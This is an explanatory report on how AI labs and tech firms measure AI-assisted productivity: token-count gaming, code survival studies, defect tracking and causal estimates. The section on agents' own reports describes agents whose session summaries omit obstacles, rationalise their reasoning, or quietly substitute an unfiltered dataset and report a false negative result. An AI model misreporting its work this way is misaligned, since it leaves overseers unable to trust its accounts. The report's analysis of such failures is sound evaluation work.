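Researchers who know that managers look at token counts have a reason to use more tokens, whether or not the research needs them. In 2026 several large technology companies created this incentive by setting targets for AI use or letting employees compete in rankings, and people started calling the resulting behavior "tokenmaxxing". Most known cases involve software engineers rather than frontier researchers, but a laboratory's usage log would be just as easy to inflate.

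### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Token counts normally tell you something about work because people give agents tasks they want done. Once the count itself earns something, people can raise it in whatever way costs them least, and the cheapest way depends on the unit:

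| What the employer counts | A cheap way to raise it |
|---|---|
| Agent hours | Leave agents running with nothing useful to do |
| Tokens | Give agents needless tasks |
| Dollars | Send simple questions to the most expensive model |
| Sessions or queries | Split one task into several, or repeat a prompt |
| Share of staff using AI each week | Ask one trivial question a week |

Few of these tricks raise every unit. Splitting a task adds sessions but few tokens, and using an expensive model adds dollars but not necessarily tokens. A laboratory that stores all the units therefore has some chance of noticing them.

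A Microsoft engineer described several such habits to Gergely in *The Pulse*, a software engineering newsletter. The engineer asks an agent questions that the documentation already answers, has it prototype features that nobody intends to build, and uses it for jobs that would be quicker by hand. The engineer does this to avoid looking like someone who uses too little AI, rather than to top Microsoft's ranking. Padding can therefore come from ordinary users as well as the few at the top.

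Salesforce gave its engineers a widget showing their own spending next to a minimum expected amount, at one point $100 for Claude Code and $70 for Cursor. They could also look up any colleague's spending, and many reportedly aimed slightly above the average. Spending can then keep rising even if the work doesn't change. If everyone on a team spends 10 percent more than the previous month's average, the average triples in a year.

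### Rankings at Meta, Amazon and OpenAI

The best-known ranking was Claudeonomics, which a Meta employee built from company data. According to *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026), it covered more than 85,000 employees and gave titles such as "Token Legend" to the top 250. Staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. The top user accounted for 281 billion, about 400 times the average, which works out to roughly 108,000 tokens a second. Much of that user's total may have been repeated context rather than new text.

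The cost is uncertain for the same reason. Munis priced the top user's tokens at $5 per million, for a total of more than $1.4 million. At a tenth of that price, the rate for cached tokens, the total would be about $140,000. Gergely estimated that the whole company's usage would have cost $900 million at list prices, and perhaps over $100 million after discounts.

Some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees compete for token consumption on an internal AI leaderboard*. Engineers told Gergely that anyone who read the prompts of people at the top of the ranking could see that they were producing throwaway work. The ranking closed two days after The Information reported on it. Meta said the employee had chosen to take it down without being asked by the company. Meta also had an official token dashboard for software engineers,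 so the closure did not mean it had stopped tracking token use.

Amazon's target was for more than 80 percent of developers to use AI each week. In May the Financial Times reported that staff were using MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, to automate unnecessary tasks and raise their token counts. Kirorank, an employee-built ranking based on activity in Amazon's coding tool Kiro, encouraged similar behaviour. Amazon shut the ranking down, and a senior vice-president, Dave Treadwell, asked staff not to "use AI just for the sake of using AI".

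Amazon told employees that token statistics would not enter performance reviews, but NeuronFeed's *Amazon employees tokenmaxxing to hit AI usage targets on internal leaderboards*, summarising the Financial Times report, quotes an employee as saying that "managers are looking at it". Amazon then restricted the statistics to employees and their managers, so managers could still see them. Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* quotes a statement in which the company called Kirorank an unapproved beta project. Amazon added that it neither required teams to use AI nor tracked usage as a performance metric, and that it monitored tokens to understand costs and efficiency.

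Amazon's position became less clear in October, when it published a memo to its engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The memo called token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" but said they correlate well with the results that matter. It also said it was appropriate for engineers to use the metrics, with care, when thinking about their careers. It did not specify whether the metrics enter formal reviews or promotion decisions, as *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) pointed out. Even if they don't, an engineer who read the memo could reasonably decide that a low count was risky.

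Frontier laboratories have rankings too. Munis reported that OpenAI had one, and that its top user used 210 billion tokens in a single week in March, a daily rate more than three times that of Meta's top user. This isn't evidence that OpenAI's researchers pad their usage, but anyone interpreting the company's daily spending figures would want to know who could see the ranking and whether a high place earned anything. A contest for first place would probably inflate the 90th percentile more than the median, while a minimum like Salesforce's would inflate the median more.

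### The case for mandates and rankings

People often ignore a new tool until someone gives them a reason to try it. In *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026), the analyst Gil Luria criticised Amazon's incentives but said that most people won't change how they work without an incentive.

The best evidence on both sides comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a study of a Chinese medical-device company with an internal AI assistant. In the assistant's first month, only 14.8 percent of the roughly 5,000 eligible employees tried it. The company then required 200 queries a month and threatened repeat offenders with fines of about 2 percent of average monthly pay. A month later, 46 percent had used the assistant at least once, and by the end of June 59.1 percent had. The rule started everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, but the sudden jump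 would be hard to explain without the rule.

Much of the additional use was padding. Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent sent exactly 200 queries and 95 percent sent no more than 220. Thirty-one percent of the queries were exact repeats or unrelated to work. The true share of padding could be higher, because needless work questions and reworded repeats would count as good use.

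After staff complained, the company lowered the requirement to 100. Some branches adopted the new target months before others, and 15 of the 42 in the study kept the old one through December 2025, so Gong and colleagues could compare employees under the two targets in the same month. The lower target cut usage by about 29 queries per employee a month, or 30 percent, and about 90 percent of that drop was in repeated or off-task queries. Useful queries fell by an estimated 2.7, with a margin of error running from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 6. Sales per salesperson rose by 7 percent, but that result is based on only eight branches.

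Conaway (2026), in *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, also sees benefits in the rankings, writing that they can get hesitant developers to experiment and can identify skilled users who might teach others. The article was written for DORA, a research programme that studies software teams. About 30 percent of developers in DORA's research had little or no trust in AI output. But Conaway also lists wasted money, careless review of AI-written code, stress, and people hiding their best prompts from colleagues they want to outrank, and concludes that the harms largely outweigh the benefits.

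That seems right for a laboratory whose researchers already use agents every day, since they have little reluctance left to overcome. Conaway goes further, calling company-wide totals meaningless and individual scores harmful. He recommends figures by team, application or use case. Team figures may be good for managing software projects, but in a laboratory with teams of eight they would expose individuals, and the pace of research concerns the whole laboratory.

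### What padding does to linked records

Suppose that half of the invented laboratory's 200 researchers each use $200 of model time a day and complete 15 experiments a quarter, while the other half each use $1,000 and complete 25. Each extra $100 a day is associated with 1.25 more experiments a quarter. The laboratory then introduces a ranking, and half the people in each group add $800 a day of padding without any change in anyone's research.

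| Researchers | Useful spending per day | Logged spending per day | Experiments per quarter |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | $200 | $200 | 15 |
| 50 | $200 | $1,000 | 15 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 25 |
| 50 | $1,000 | $1,800 | 25 |

The people logged at $1,000 are now a mixture of light users who pad and heavy users who don't, and they average 20 experiments. A straight line fitted to all 200 researchers gives only 0.625 more experiments per $100, half the original figure. In general, if the padding is unrelated to useful spending and to results:

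> measured slope = original slope × variance of useful spending / (variance of useful spending + variance of padding)

Both variances are 160,000 here, so the slope halves. Adding more researchers to the sample would not correct it.

Padding in response to a minimum is worse because it depends on how much people already use. If the laboratory required $1,000 a day, the light users would top up to that amount, everyone would log the same figure, and nobody could estimate a slope. If the light users were nervous and went to $1,400, higher logged spending would go with fewer experiments. The medical-device company's totals could mislead in a similar way. When it lowered its target, AI use fell and sales rose, and an analyst with only those two numbers might have concluded that AI was bad for sales.

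Rewarding output can have the opposite effect and create a relation where none existed. Suppose agents make no difference to how much the laboratory learns. Each of the 200 researchers investigates 20 questions a quarter, and half of them use agents heavily. The laboratory then announces bonuses for completed experiments. The heavy users have their agents split half of their questions in two, and now log 30 experiments each. The light users would have to split questions by hand, so they stay at 20. In the linked records, heavy users complete 50 percent more experiments, even though each group still produces 20 of the quarter's 40 adopted changes. A strict written definition of an experiment would stop the crudest splitting, but an agent can write two plausible questions almost as easily as one.

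A company that rewards both AI usage and output can find a misleading correlation between them even if nobody uses an agent to inflate the output, because the people who care most about rewards will raise both numbers. Terkowitz attributes the correlation at Amazon to better delivery by the teams that have embraced AI most, and to others falling behind. That may well be true, but some of the correlation could come from ambitious people focusing on whatever their managers can see.

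### Looking for padding in the logs

A laboratory can start by looking at AI usage that isn't linked to any work product, such as a code change, an experiment or a document. In the example with the ranking, total spending rose from $120,000 to $200,000 a day. If $84,000 of that daily spending was linked to products before the increase and $92,000 after it, then 90 percent of the extra spending was unlinked, and the unlinked share of the total rose from 30 to 54 percent.

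The change in unlinked sessions after the ranking was introduced is more informative than their level, because some unlinked sessions are failed ideas or useful conversations and others have lost an identifier. If the laboratory changed its logging when it introduced the ranking, the comparison is of little use. A link also doesn't prove that the work was useful, because people can commit throwaway prototypes. Someone should therefore read a random sample of sessions from before and after the ranking, preferably without knowing which period each session came from.

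Counts that cluster just above a minimum are a clearer sign, because there is no natural reason for so many people to need exactly 200 queries a month. Timing also helps. At the medical-device company, each working day accounted for about 3 percent of the month's queries in the first half of the month and 7 to 8 percent in the final days. In a laboratory, a surge just before performance reviews could be due to the reviews or to a large training run with a deadline at the same time. Comparing teams with different review dates would help to distinguish the two, as would checking whether completed experiments rose along with token use.

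Terkowitz advises managers to check whether people at the 90th percentile of AI use deliver correspondingly more, and to find out why people at the 10th percentile use so little. At Microsoft, vice-presidents who spend most of the day in meetings and rarely write code reached the top 20 of the token ranking. They may have been padding their usage, or agents may have let them build things again, and it's impossible to tell which from token counts alone.

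The most convincing test is to remove the target and measure what changes. The invented laboratory could remove its ranking from a randomly chosen half of its 25 teams, and from the rest two months later. If token use fell in the first group relative to the second, but experiments and adopted changes did not, most of the lost usage was probably padding. But changes are adopted months after the usage that contributed to them, so two months would be too short to rule out a loss of useful exploration. If token use didn't fall, the data could still be unreliable, because staff may not believe that managers have stopped looking at it.

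### Measuring without setting a target

The simplest remedy is to drop usage targets and rankings, in addition to banning the use of linked records in appraisals. A laboratory that has used such incentives should record when each one started and ended and which teams it covered. Analysts can then exclude those periods or estimate the relation between usage and milestones separately for them.

If the laboratory needs to encourage adoption, it can ask researchers for something small and temporary, such as trying an agent on one real task and writing down how it went. Researchers who find the agent useless should be able to report that safely. Terkowitz's memo sets a good example by using the phrase "a finding, not a failing" for work that doesn't benefit from current AI tools.

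Shopify built an early token ranking in 2025 and later renamed it a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, told Gergely that he talks to the biggest spenders about what they are doing. The company also cuts off access when someone's spending spikes within a day, and the person can restore it if the spike was deliberate. The cutoff catches agents left running by accident and has exposed bugs in Shopify's infrastructure, but it wouldn't catch someone who padded their usage by a steady amount every day.

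Other companies have moved to measures closer to results. Amazon adopted "normalised deployments", which tracks engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code, and Salesforce introduced "Agentic Work Units", which count completed work. Conaway suggests cost per accepted change and the rate at which teams have to redo code. These measures are harder to inflate than token counts, but Goodhart's law applies to them too. A team can lower its cost per accepted change by submitting many tiny changes. The linked dataset should therefore include at least one measure that nobody is rewarded for, so that the laboratory can notice when the others diverge from it.

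Anthropic says that it doesn't reward people for how many lines of code they write, and that its staff produce more code simply because they use AI to write it. This matters because Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the company's eightfold rise in merged code to estimate that coding agents alone had given its researchers an uplift of more than twofold. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the estimate, which assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If a third of today's lines were padding, the eightfold rise would shrink to about fivefold.

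Staff may pad their counts even without a formal reward. Some Amazon staff did so although the company had said that usage was not a performance metric. Anthropic keeps similar counts. Its *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics* announced a dashboard of merged pull requests and committed lines for customers, and reported that its own engineers' merged pull requests per day had risen by 67 percent as they adopted Claude Code. Whether such counts affect behaviour inside Anthropic probably depends on who can see them by name. People are very unlikely to have written eight times as much code to impress their managers, but that motive could easily explain a rise of 10 or 20 percent between two quarters.

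## Checking that the output held up

Even if nobody inflates their AI use, some of the work a laboratory counts will turn out to be faulty. An experiment may have trained on the wrong data, or an agent's code may contain a bug that takes someone a week to find. The laboratory therefore has to keep checking its output for some time after counting it.

Suppose the invented laboratory finds that 10 percent of last quarter's 3,000 experiments were invalid, and 20 percent of this quarter's 4,000. Valid experiments then rose from 2,700 to 3,200, or 19 percent, compared with 33 percent in the raw count. The comparison is fair only if people looked equally hard for mistakes in both quarters and had equally long to find them. If they had found only half of this quarter's invalid experiments so far, the laboratory would count 3,600 valid ones and report a 33 percent rise, the same as in the raw count.

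### Churn, reverts and failures

Software teams have standard measures of whether their changes hold up:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Code churn | New lines that someone rewrites or deletes within a set time ÷ all new lines |
| Revert rate | Merged changes that someone later undoes ÷ all merged changes |
| Change failure rate | Deployments that cause a failure needing immediate repair ÷ all deployments |
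| Rework rate | Unplanned deployments that fix a bug users have met ÷ all deployments |
| Time to restore service | Time of recovery − time of failure, usually given as a median |

A deployment puts new code into use. In a research laboratory, this could be a new version of the scheduler or the data loader that every experiment uses.

Churn counts a renamed variable the same way as a serious bug fix, and the revert rate misses bad changes that people repair instead of undoing. Rates also don't show volume, so if deployments double while the change failure rate stays at 4 percent, there are twice as many failures to repair. Total downtime then stays the same only if the average repair takes half as long. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that the increase led Spotify to review its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes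 back.

### Why recent code looks better

Recent code has had less time to go wrong. Suppose 10 percent of a team's unchanged lines change every month, whoever wrote them. Three months ago the team merged 1,000 lines written by people, and one month ago it merged 1,000 written by agents. Today 729 of the human lines and 900 of the agents' lines are unchanged, so the agents' code seems more durable, but only because it is newer.

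A survival curve avoids this by plotting the share of lines still unchanged at each age. The usual way to calculate one, the Kaplan-Meier method, uses only the lines that the team has followed for long enough. In the first month 200 of 2,000 lines changed. Only the older batch has reached a second and third month, when 90 of 900 and then 81 of 810 changed:

> share unchanged after 3 months = (1 − 200/2,000) × (1 − 90/900) × (1 − 81/810) = 73%

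Statisticians call the 900 newer lines "censored" because we know only that they lasted at least a month. The method assumes that they will survive at the same rate as the older lines, which may be wrong if a new model wrote them.

Studies often compare two curves with a hazard ratio, which here is the rate at which agents' lines that are still unchanged get changed, divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that agents' lines change 1.5 times as fast, and a ratio below 1 that they change more slowly.

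Another mistake is to count rewritten lines as survivors when calculating the share of lines deleted. Suppose people rewrite 50 of 100 lines on the first day and later delete 10 of the other 50. They deleted 20 percent of the lines that were still there to delete, but an analyst who counts the 50 rewritten lines as survivors gets 10 percent. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) traces a set of wrong estimates to this error, which would make a team that rewrites a lot of code look as if it seldom had to delete any.

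### How long AI-written code lasts

Much of the worry about AI-written code comes from GitClear, which sells tools for analysing code repositories. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that churn within two weeks rose as AI coding assistants spread. GitClear has a commercial interest in managers worrying about code quality, but a bigger problem is that it measured total churn without separating AI-written code from the rest, so anything else that changed in those years could have contributed to the rise.

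Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines of code that agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects by August 2025, tracking them to the end of that year. Within the same project, agents' lines were changed at a lower rate than people's, with a hazard ratio of 0.83. This result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. When every line was weighted equally instead, the difference was not statistically significant.

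Rahman and colleagues imagine 100 pull requests to show why weighting matters. One adds 10,000 lines, which someone reformats a week later, and each of the other 99 adds 10 lines that never change. The share of work that changed is 91 percent when weighted by line and 1 percent when weighted by pull request. A laboratory should weight by pull request to learn whether a typical change lasts, and by line to learn how much rewriting it does.

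*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. At the end, 75.8 percent of agents' lines were unchanged, compared with 65.6 percent of human lines. But the agents' lines tended to be younger, and projects differed widely. A survival model that compared code within projects gave a hazard ratio of 1.11, with a margin of error from 0.85 to 1.45, so it showed no clear difference between agents' and human code.

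Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of the lines written by agents and 2.7 percent of those written by humans. Agents' code also changed faster relative to human code in projects that merged more work without review, with the relative rate rising about 6 percent for every 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges. This is only a correlation, and projects that review less may differ in other ways.

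In a different dataset, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, also found that agents' pull requests were fixed more often than human ones. They looked for later pull requests that edited the same files within 30 days, then used people and an AI judge to check that each one fixed the original change. Such a fix followed 3.68 percent of agents' pull requests and 2.34 percent of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. Half of the fixes came in the first week, so a 30-day check would be quick enough to include in a quarterly report.

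These results are compatible with Rahman and colleagues' finding, since people could leave most of an agent's code alone and still find more bugs in it. But a later paper by the same team, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, casts doubt on the difference in bug fixes. After the team corrected for labelling errors, about 24 percent of the commits that changed existing code were bug fixes, whether agents or people had written that code. The team also ran 88 analyses with different but defensible methods. For agents that developers supervise closely, mostly GitHub's Copilot, the code lasted longer than human code in 24 of 44 analyses, showed no clear difference in 19, and changed sooner in one. For Devin, a more autonomous agent, 40 of 44 analyses showed no clear difference.

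Devin's results show how easily a method can create an effect. When the analysis pooled projects and treated every line as independent evidence, Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 versions. But lines in the same project tend to change together. For example, a single commit that reformats a file may change thousands of lines. When the analysis allowed for this, Devin's code changed sooner in only three versions.

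These studies give little support to the fear that AI-written code is disposable. The evidence that it needs more bug fixes is stronger. Two teams found this with different data, and even if fixes make up an equal share of changes to AI-written and human-written code, AI-written code could still need more fixes per line. Much of the code came from 2025 agents far weaker than today's, so a frontier laboratory would do better to reuse the studies' methods than to rely on their numbers.

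### Faster delivery, less stability

The surveys by DORA, the research programme that Conaway writes for, cover whole teams rather than lines of code. A vendor's summary, DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*, gives the 2024 results: a 25 percent increase in AI adoption went with 1.5 percent lower delivery throughput and 7.2 percent lower stability. (Throughput is roughly how quickly and often a team delivers changes, and stability is how seldom they fail or need unplanned repairs.)

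*DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that AI adoption was now associated with higher throughput but still with lower stability. Presenting the results, Google Cloud (2025) suggested that AI speeds up development and exposes weaknesses later in the process, because teams without strong automated tests and quick feedback can't handle the extra changes. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget (2025) that he was not surprised that throughput improved first, since there is always pressure to move faster. The survey relies on people's reports about their own teams, and the teams that adopted AI most may have been different to begin with.

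Denisov-Blanch's group at Stanford measures output from code repositories instead. Panels of 10 to 15 experts rated code changes on how long they would take, how complex they were and how easy they would be to maintain, and the group trained a model to reproduce the ratings. *How to Quantify AI ROI in Software Engineering* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reported that 46 teams using AI had a median productivity gain of about 10 percent over 46 similar teams that didn't, and that the gap between the best and worst teams was widening. Gains tended to be larger in cleaner codebases, with good tests and documentation, which fits Google Cloud's explanation.

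A manager who counts only pull requests can miss a drop in code quality and a rise in rework, as the figures for one 350-person team in the research show. In the four months after the team adopted AI, its pull requests rose by 14 percent compared with the four months before. But code quality fell by 9 percent, rework rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level, and effective output hardly changed. "Rework" here means changes to recent code, so it is closer to churn than to DORA's rework rate. A before-and-after comparison of one team can't show that AI caused these changes.

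DORA and Stanford both found faster delivery on average, but DORA's survey also linked it to lower stability, and Stanford found more rework in at least one large team. Neither studied frontier AI research, where a bad change may ruin an experiment without any visible failure.

### The same checks for research

A laboratory can adapt the software measures to its own milestones:

- **Rerun rate:** experiments that someone repeats because of a bug ÷ experiments completed
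- **Scale-up failure rate:** gains that disappear in a larger run ÷ gains tested in a larger run
- **Removal rate:** adopted changes that a team later removes as faulty ÷ changes adopted
- **Faulty-evaluation rate:** experiments that relied on a faulty test ÷ experiments completed

When someone reruns an experiment because of a bug, the laboratory should mark the original run as invalid and link it to the rerun. Otherwise both runs count as completed experiments, and an agent that makes more mistakes appears to do more research.

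Gains can fail at larger scale even if nobody made a mistake. Suppose 5 percent of the ideas a team tries help, and its small-scale test passes 80 percent of the good ideas and 5 percent of the useless ones. Of 1,000 ideas, about 40 good ones and 48 useless ones pass, so a perfect large-scale test would reject 54 percent of the apparent gains. If agents make testing so easy that the team tries weaker ideas, and only 2 percent help, 16 good ones and 49 useless ones pass. The failure rate rises to 75 percent, although the code is as good as before. A stricter small-scale test would lower that rate, but more code review would not.

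The reason for a removal also matters, because a change can leave the recipe without having failed. If a team replaces its near-duplicate filter with a better one, the old filter was still useful, but if the team removes it for deleting useful text, adopting it was a mistake. The pull request that removes a change should give the reason. Removals need a survival curve too, because a change adopted last week has had almost no time to fail.

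Faulty evaluations may be the most damaging because so many experiments use the same ones. Suppose some questions in a test also appear many times in the training data. The near-duplicate filter removes most of those copies, so the model memorises fewer answers and its score falls. The laboratory then rejects a useful filter. If 300 experiments used that test, all 300 results are in doubt. The laboratory should therefore report both how many tests were faulty and how many experiments they affected.

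### Exploratory code and the training recipe

High churn is normal in exploratory code. A researcher may write a script to test one idea, see the result, and change half of the script to test the next. Very low churn might mean that nobody was acting on the results. *Between the Commits* (2026), which analysed a program written entirely by AI, found 79.2 percent of the churn in three modules. Those modules contained the core reverse-engineering code, where the developer had to find out how something worked while writing the code. Most of the program's code blocks never changed.

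The main training recipe is different because an edit should be added only after experiments have supported it. If a team changes the same setting three times in two weeks, either the evidence was poor or someone skipped a test. A large run may then waste weeks of computation on thousands of chips before anyone notices the mistake. A recipe that improves quickly will also change often, so the warning sign is repeated repair of recent edits rather than new edits that build on them.

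Measuring churn across exploratory and production code together can produce a false alarm. Suppose churn is 40 percent in exploratory code and 4 percent in production code. If the exploratory share of new lines rises from 20 to 60 percent because agents make scripts easier to write, overall churn rises from about 11 to 26 percent, even though the rate for each kind of code stays the same. A laboratory should publish the two rates separately.

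### Looking for defects before they cause trouble

All these measures depend on someone finding the faults, and AI can help with that too. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on Claude now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before the changes are merged. The company ran the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier claude.ai incidents before they reached users.

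Those bugs had got past strong engineers, so catching a third of them is impressive. The figure doesn't measure how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, or how often people would have ignored a correct warning. It also concerns incidents in a product, where users notice when something breaks, but a bug that slightly lowers a model's score may never become an incident. Anthropic's staff don't entirely agree about the quality of Claude's code, but many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026.

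Chan and colleagues propose tracking defects across research output, including faults that cause no incident. A company would draw random samples of AI-generated pull requests, analyses of experimental data, and logs of how someone or something monitored a training run. For each item it would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, and how
- how much AI helped with the review
- what defects it had, and how severe they were
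- whether they came to light during review, before production or afterwards

The company would then report the share of items with defects and how long the defects took to find, separated by severity. It should also record the level of review. If defects rise while review stays the same, the output has probably got worse, but if review has also become stricter, people may be finding more of the defects.

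Chan and colleagues rate this as one of the harder metrics to set up. People agree more easily that a crash is a defect than that an analysis is flawed, and many outputs mix human and AI work. Existing checks may also be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make AI output seem more accurate than it is.

A second review can help estimate how many defects the first one missed. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 200 analyses. One finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12, which suggests that the second reviewer found about half of all the defects, so the total is about 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. If both reviewers are copies of the same model, they will tend to miss the same defects, and the true total will be higher than this estimate.

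### Why an agent's own report is weak evidence

Coding agents usually end a session with a summary of what they did. These summaries are not a reliable record of whether an experiment worked, though using them would save time when there are thousands of experiments to check. The same agent did the work and wrote the summary, so a misunderstanding can affect both. Training may also have rewarded the agent for answers that look successful.

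A summary can also mislead by omission, for example by not mentioning that a missing file stopped the agent from doing part of the job. Reading the agent's written reasoning may not help, because, as Chan and colleagues note, models can give misleading explanations in it or rationalise their actions afterwards. Some models may also write more reliable summaries than others, so a laboratory that switched models could mistake the difference for a change in the quality of its research.

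An agent that works around an obstacle without reporting it can do more harm to research than one that crashes. Suppose an agent can't find the filtered dataset, trains both models on the unfiltered one, and reports that the filter made no difference. The run finishes, the tests pass, and the laboratory records the negative result as valid. A hash of the data each run loaded would immediately show that both models were trained on the same dataset. The laboratory can also rerun a random sample of experiments from a clean copy of the code and have a different model or a person compare the results. If an experiment supports a change to the training recipe, the laboratory should rerun it before making the change.

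## Why heavy AI users can look more productive than AI makes them

Reliable counts still don't show what researchers would have done without AI. In the invented laboratory, the 100 researchers who used agents most completed an average of 26 experiments each this quarter, and the other 100 completed 14. It is tempting to conclude that heavy AI use is worth 12 experiments. But the heavy users may be more skilled or have more chips, in which case they would have been ahead anyway:

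> observed gap = effect of AI + gap that would have existed anyway

This holds exactly, by definition. Let Y₁ be the number of experiments a person completes with heavy AI use, and Y₀ the number the same person would complete in the same quarter with light use. Then:

> mean Y₁ of heavy users − mean Y₀ of light users = (mean Y₁ of heavy users − mean Y₀ of heavy users) + (mean Y₀ of heavy users − mean Y₀ of light users)

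The laboratory measured a mean of 26 for heavy users and 14 for light users. It has no record of the heavy users' mean Y₀, which is what they would have averaged if they had used AI lightly that quarter. Heavier AI use explains the whole gap of 12 if that mean is 14, but only 2 of the 12 if it is 24. The statistical methods in this section estimate this mean in different ways. They all compare heavy use with light use, so their estimates leave out whatever light users gained from AI.

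### Who becomes a heavy user

Statisticians call the second part of the gap "selection" and a factor that affects both AI use and output a "confounder". Both are common in research laboratories. Skilled researchers complete more experiments and may also be better at directing agents. Senior researchers know which experiments are worth running and can get them approved.

The best data on who takes up coding agents comes from *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), which links tool logs to personnel records and merged pull requests for tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week before the rollout had 34 percent higher odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI than engineers who had created none. Among those who tried it, the more active engineers also had 31 percent higher odds of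 continuing to use it. Senior engineers were somewhat more likely to try it than mid-level ones, and junior engineers less likely. *Equal Access, Unequal Gains?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which developers who used AI committed more code but had been more active before the tools arrived.

Colleagues' use of the agent mattered even more. An engineer's odds of trying it were more than three times as high when over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it as when none had. Groups therefore take up agents together, and people in a group often share a project, a deadline and a compute budget, any of which could raise the group's output.

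A researcher may spend one month of a project reading and planning, then run dozens of tests the next. Agents are most useful in the second month, so AI use and experiments rise together. Agents also suit some tasks better than others. Testing a data filter at twenty strengths is easy to delegate and produces many runs, while working out why training is unstable may be harder to delegate and produce fewer. Laboratories often give new models to a few teams first, and probably don't choose those teams at random. Heavy users may also have larger compute budgets, which let them run more experiments with or without agents.

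Selection can also make the observed gap understate the effect of AI. Someone stuck on a hard problem may use agents all day and complete very little, and some heavy users are managers who run few experiments.

### Subtracting the earlier gap

Suppose the invented laboratory introduced agents at the start of this quarter and now looks up how many experiments the same people completed last quarter.

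| Average experiments per person | Last quarter | This quarter | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Heavy users | 18 | 26 | +8 |
| Light users | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| Gap | 6 | 12 | +6 |

The future heavy users were already ahead by 6, so only the other 6 can be new. This calculation is called difference-in-differences:

> estimated effect = (26 − 18) − (14 − 12) = 6

The estimate assumes that without agents both groups would have gained the same number of experiments. If both would instead have grown by the same *percentage*, the heavy users would have reached 18 × 14/12 = 21, and the estimate is 5. We can't tell from these data which assumption is better, though data from several earlier quarters would help.

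Subtracting the earlier gap removes the effect of constant differences between the groups, such as in ability, but not the effect of anything else that changed for one group when agents arrived. If the heavy users also received enough extra chips to run 3 more experiments each, perhaps only 3 of the 6 are due to AI.

The laboratory added another bias by grouping people by their AI use during the quarter, since anyone who happened to have a busy quarter was more likely to be classed as a heavy user. Grouping them by whether they had access to an agent on the first day of the quarter would avoid this, although the choice of who got access could also bias the comparison.

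### Comparing people with themselves

With weekly data, a laboratory can compare each person's heavy weeks with the same person's light weeks. A common model is:

> log(expected output of person *i* in week *t*) = αᵢ + τₜ + β × agent daysᵢₜ

Here αᵢ is a constant for each person, which accounts for ability, seniority and anything else about them that doesn't change. τₜ is a constant for each week, which accounts for holidays and deadlines that affect everyone. Each extra day of agent use in a week multiplies expected output by e^β.

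Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a version of this model with a separate effect for each number of days engineers used an agent in a week, so they didn't have to assume that every day adds the same percentage. Engineers merged 15 percent more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in their own weeks without one. In weeks when they used one on five or more days, they merged 50 percent more.

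These figures measure the effect of AI only if a person's heavy and light weeks would otherwise have been equally productive. Busy periods violate this assumption. If a researcher uses agents every day before a deadline and completes three experiments, then uses none in a quiet week and completes one, the tripling will look like an effect of agents in the model even if they made no difference. Holidays distort the estimate in the same way, because they have no agent use and no output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treated their result as an association because people may also have easier tasks in the weeks when they use agents most.

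Their comparison of tools suggests the concern is serious. Among people who used only one of the two agents, weeks with Copilot CLI had 25 percent more merged pull requests than weeks without it, but weeks with Claude Code had only 11 percent more, even though developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for autonomous work. One explanation Murphy-Hill and colleagues offer is that people used the two tools for different tasks. If task choice can produce a difference that large between tools, it can also produce one between weeks with and without a tool.

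Weekly comparisons also miss delayed benefits, so they work better for merged code than for adopted changes, which can come months after the AI use that contributed to them.

### Matching heavy users with similar people

Matching pairs each heavy user with a light user who looked alike before agents arrived, for example in past experiments, seniority, project stage and compute budget. The estimated effect is the average difference within the pairs:

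> estimated effect = (1/N) × sum of (output of heavy user − output of matched light user)

Comparing two people using their records assumes that the records contain every important difference between them. This assumption fails if the two differ in unrecorded ability, or if one has an unrecorded reason for using agents, such as a task well suited to agents.

Matching users on a single quarter's output can also make AI appear to help when it has no effect. For example, a heavy user who completed 18 experiments last quarter would be matched with a light user who also completed 18, even though light users averaged only 12. Some of the light users who reached 18 had an unusually good quarter and will probably complete fewer in the next one, whether or not AI helps. The heavy users matched with them then appear to gain from agents. Matching on average output over several quarters reduces this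 problem, called regression to the mean.

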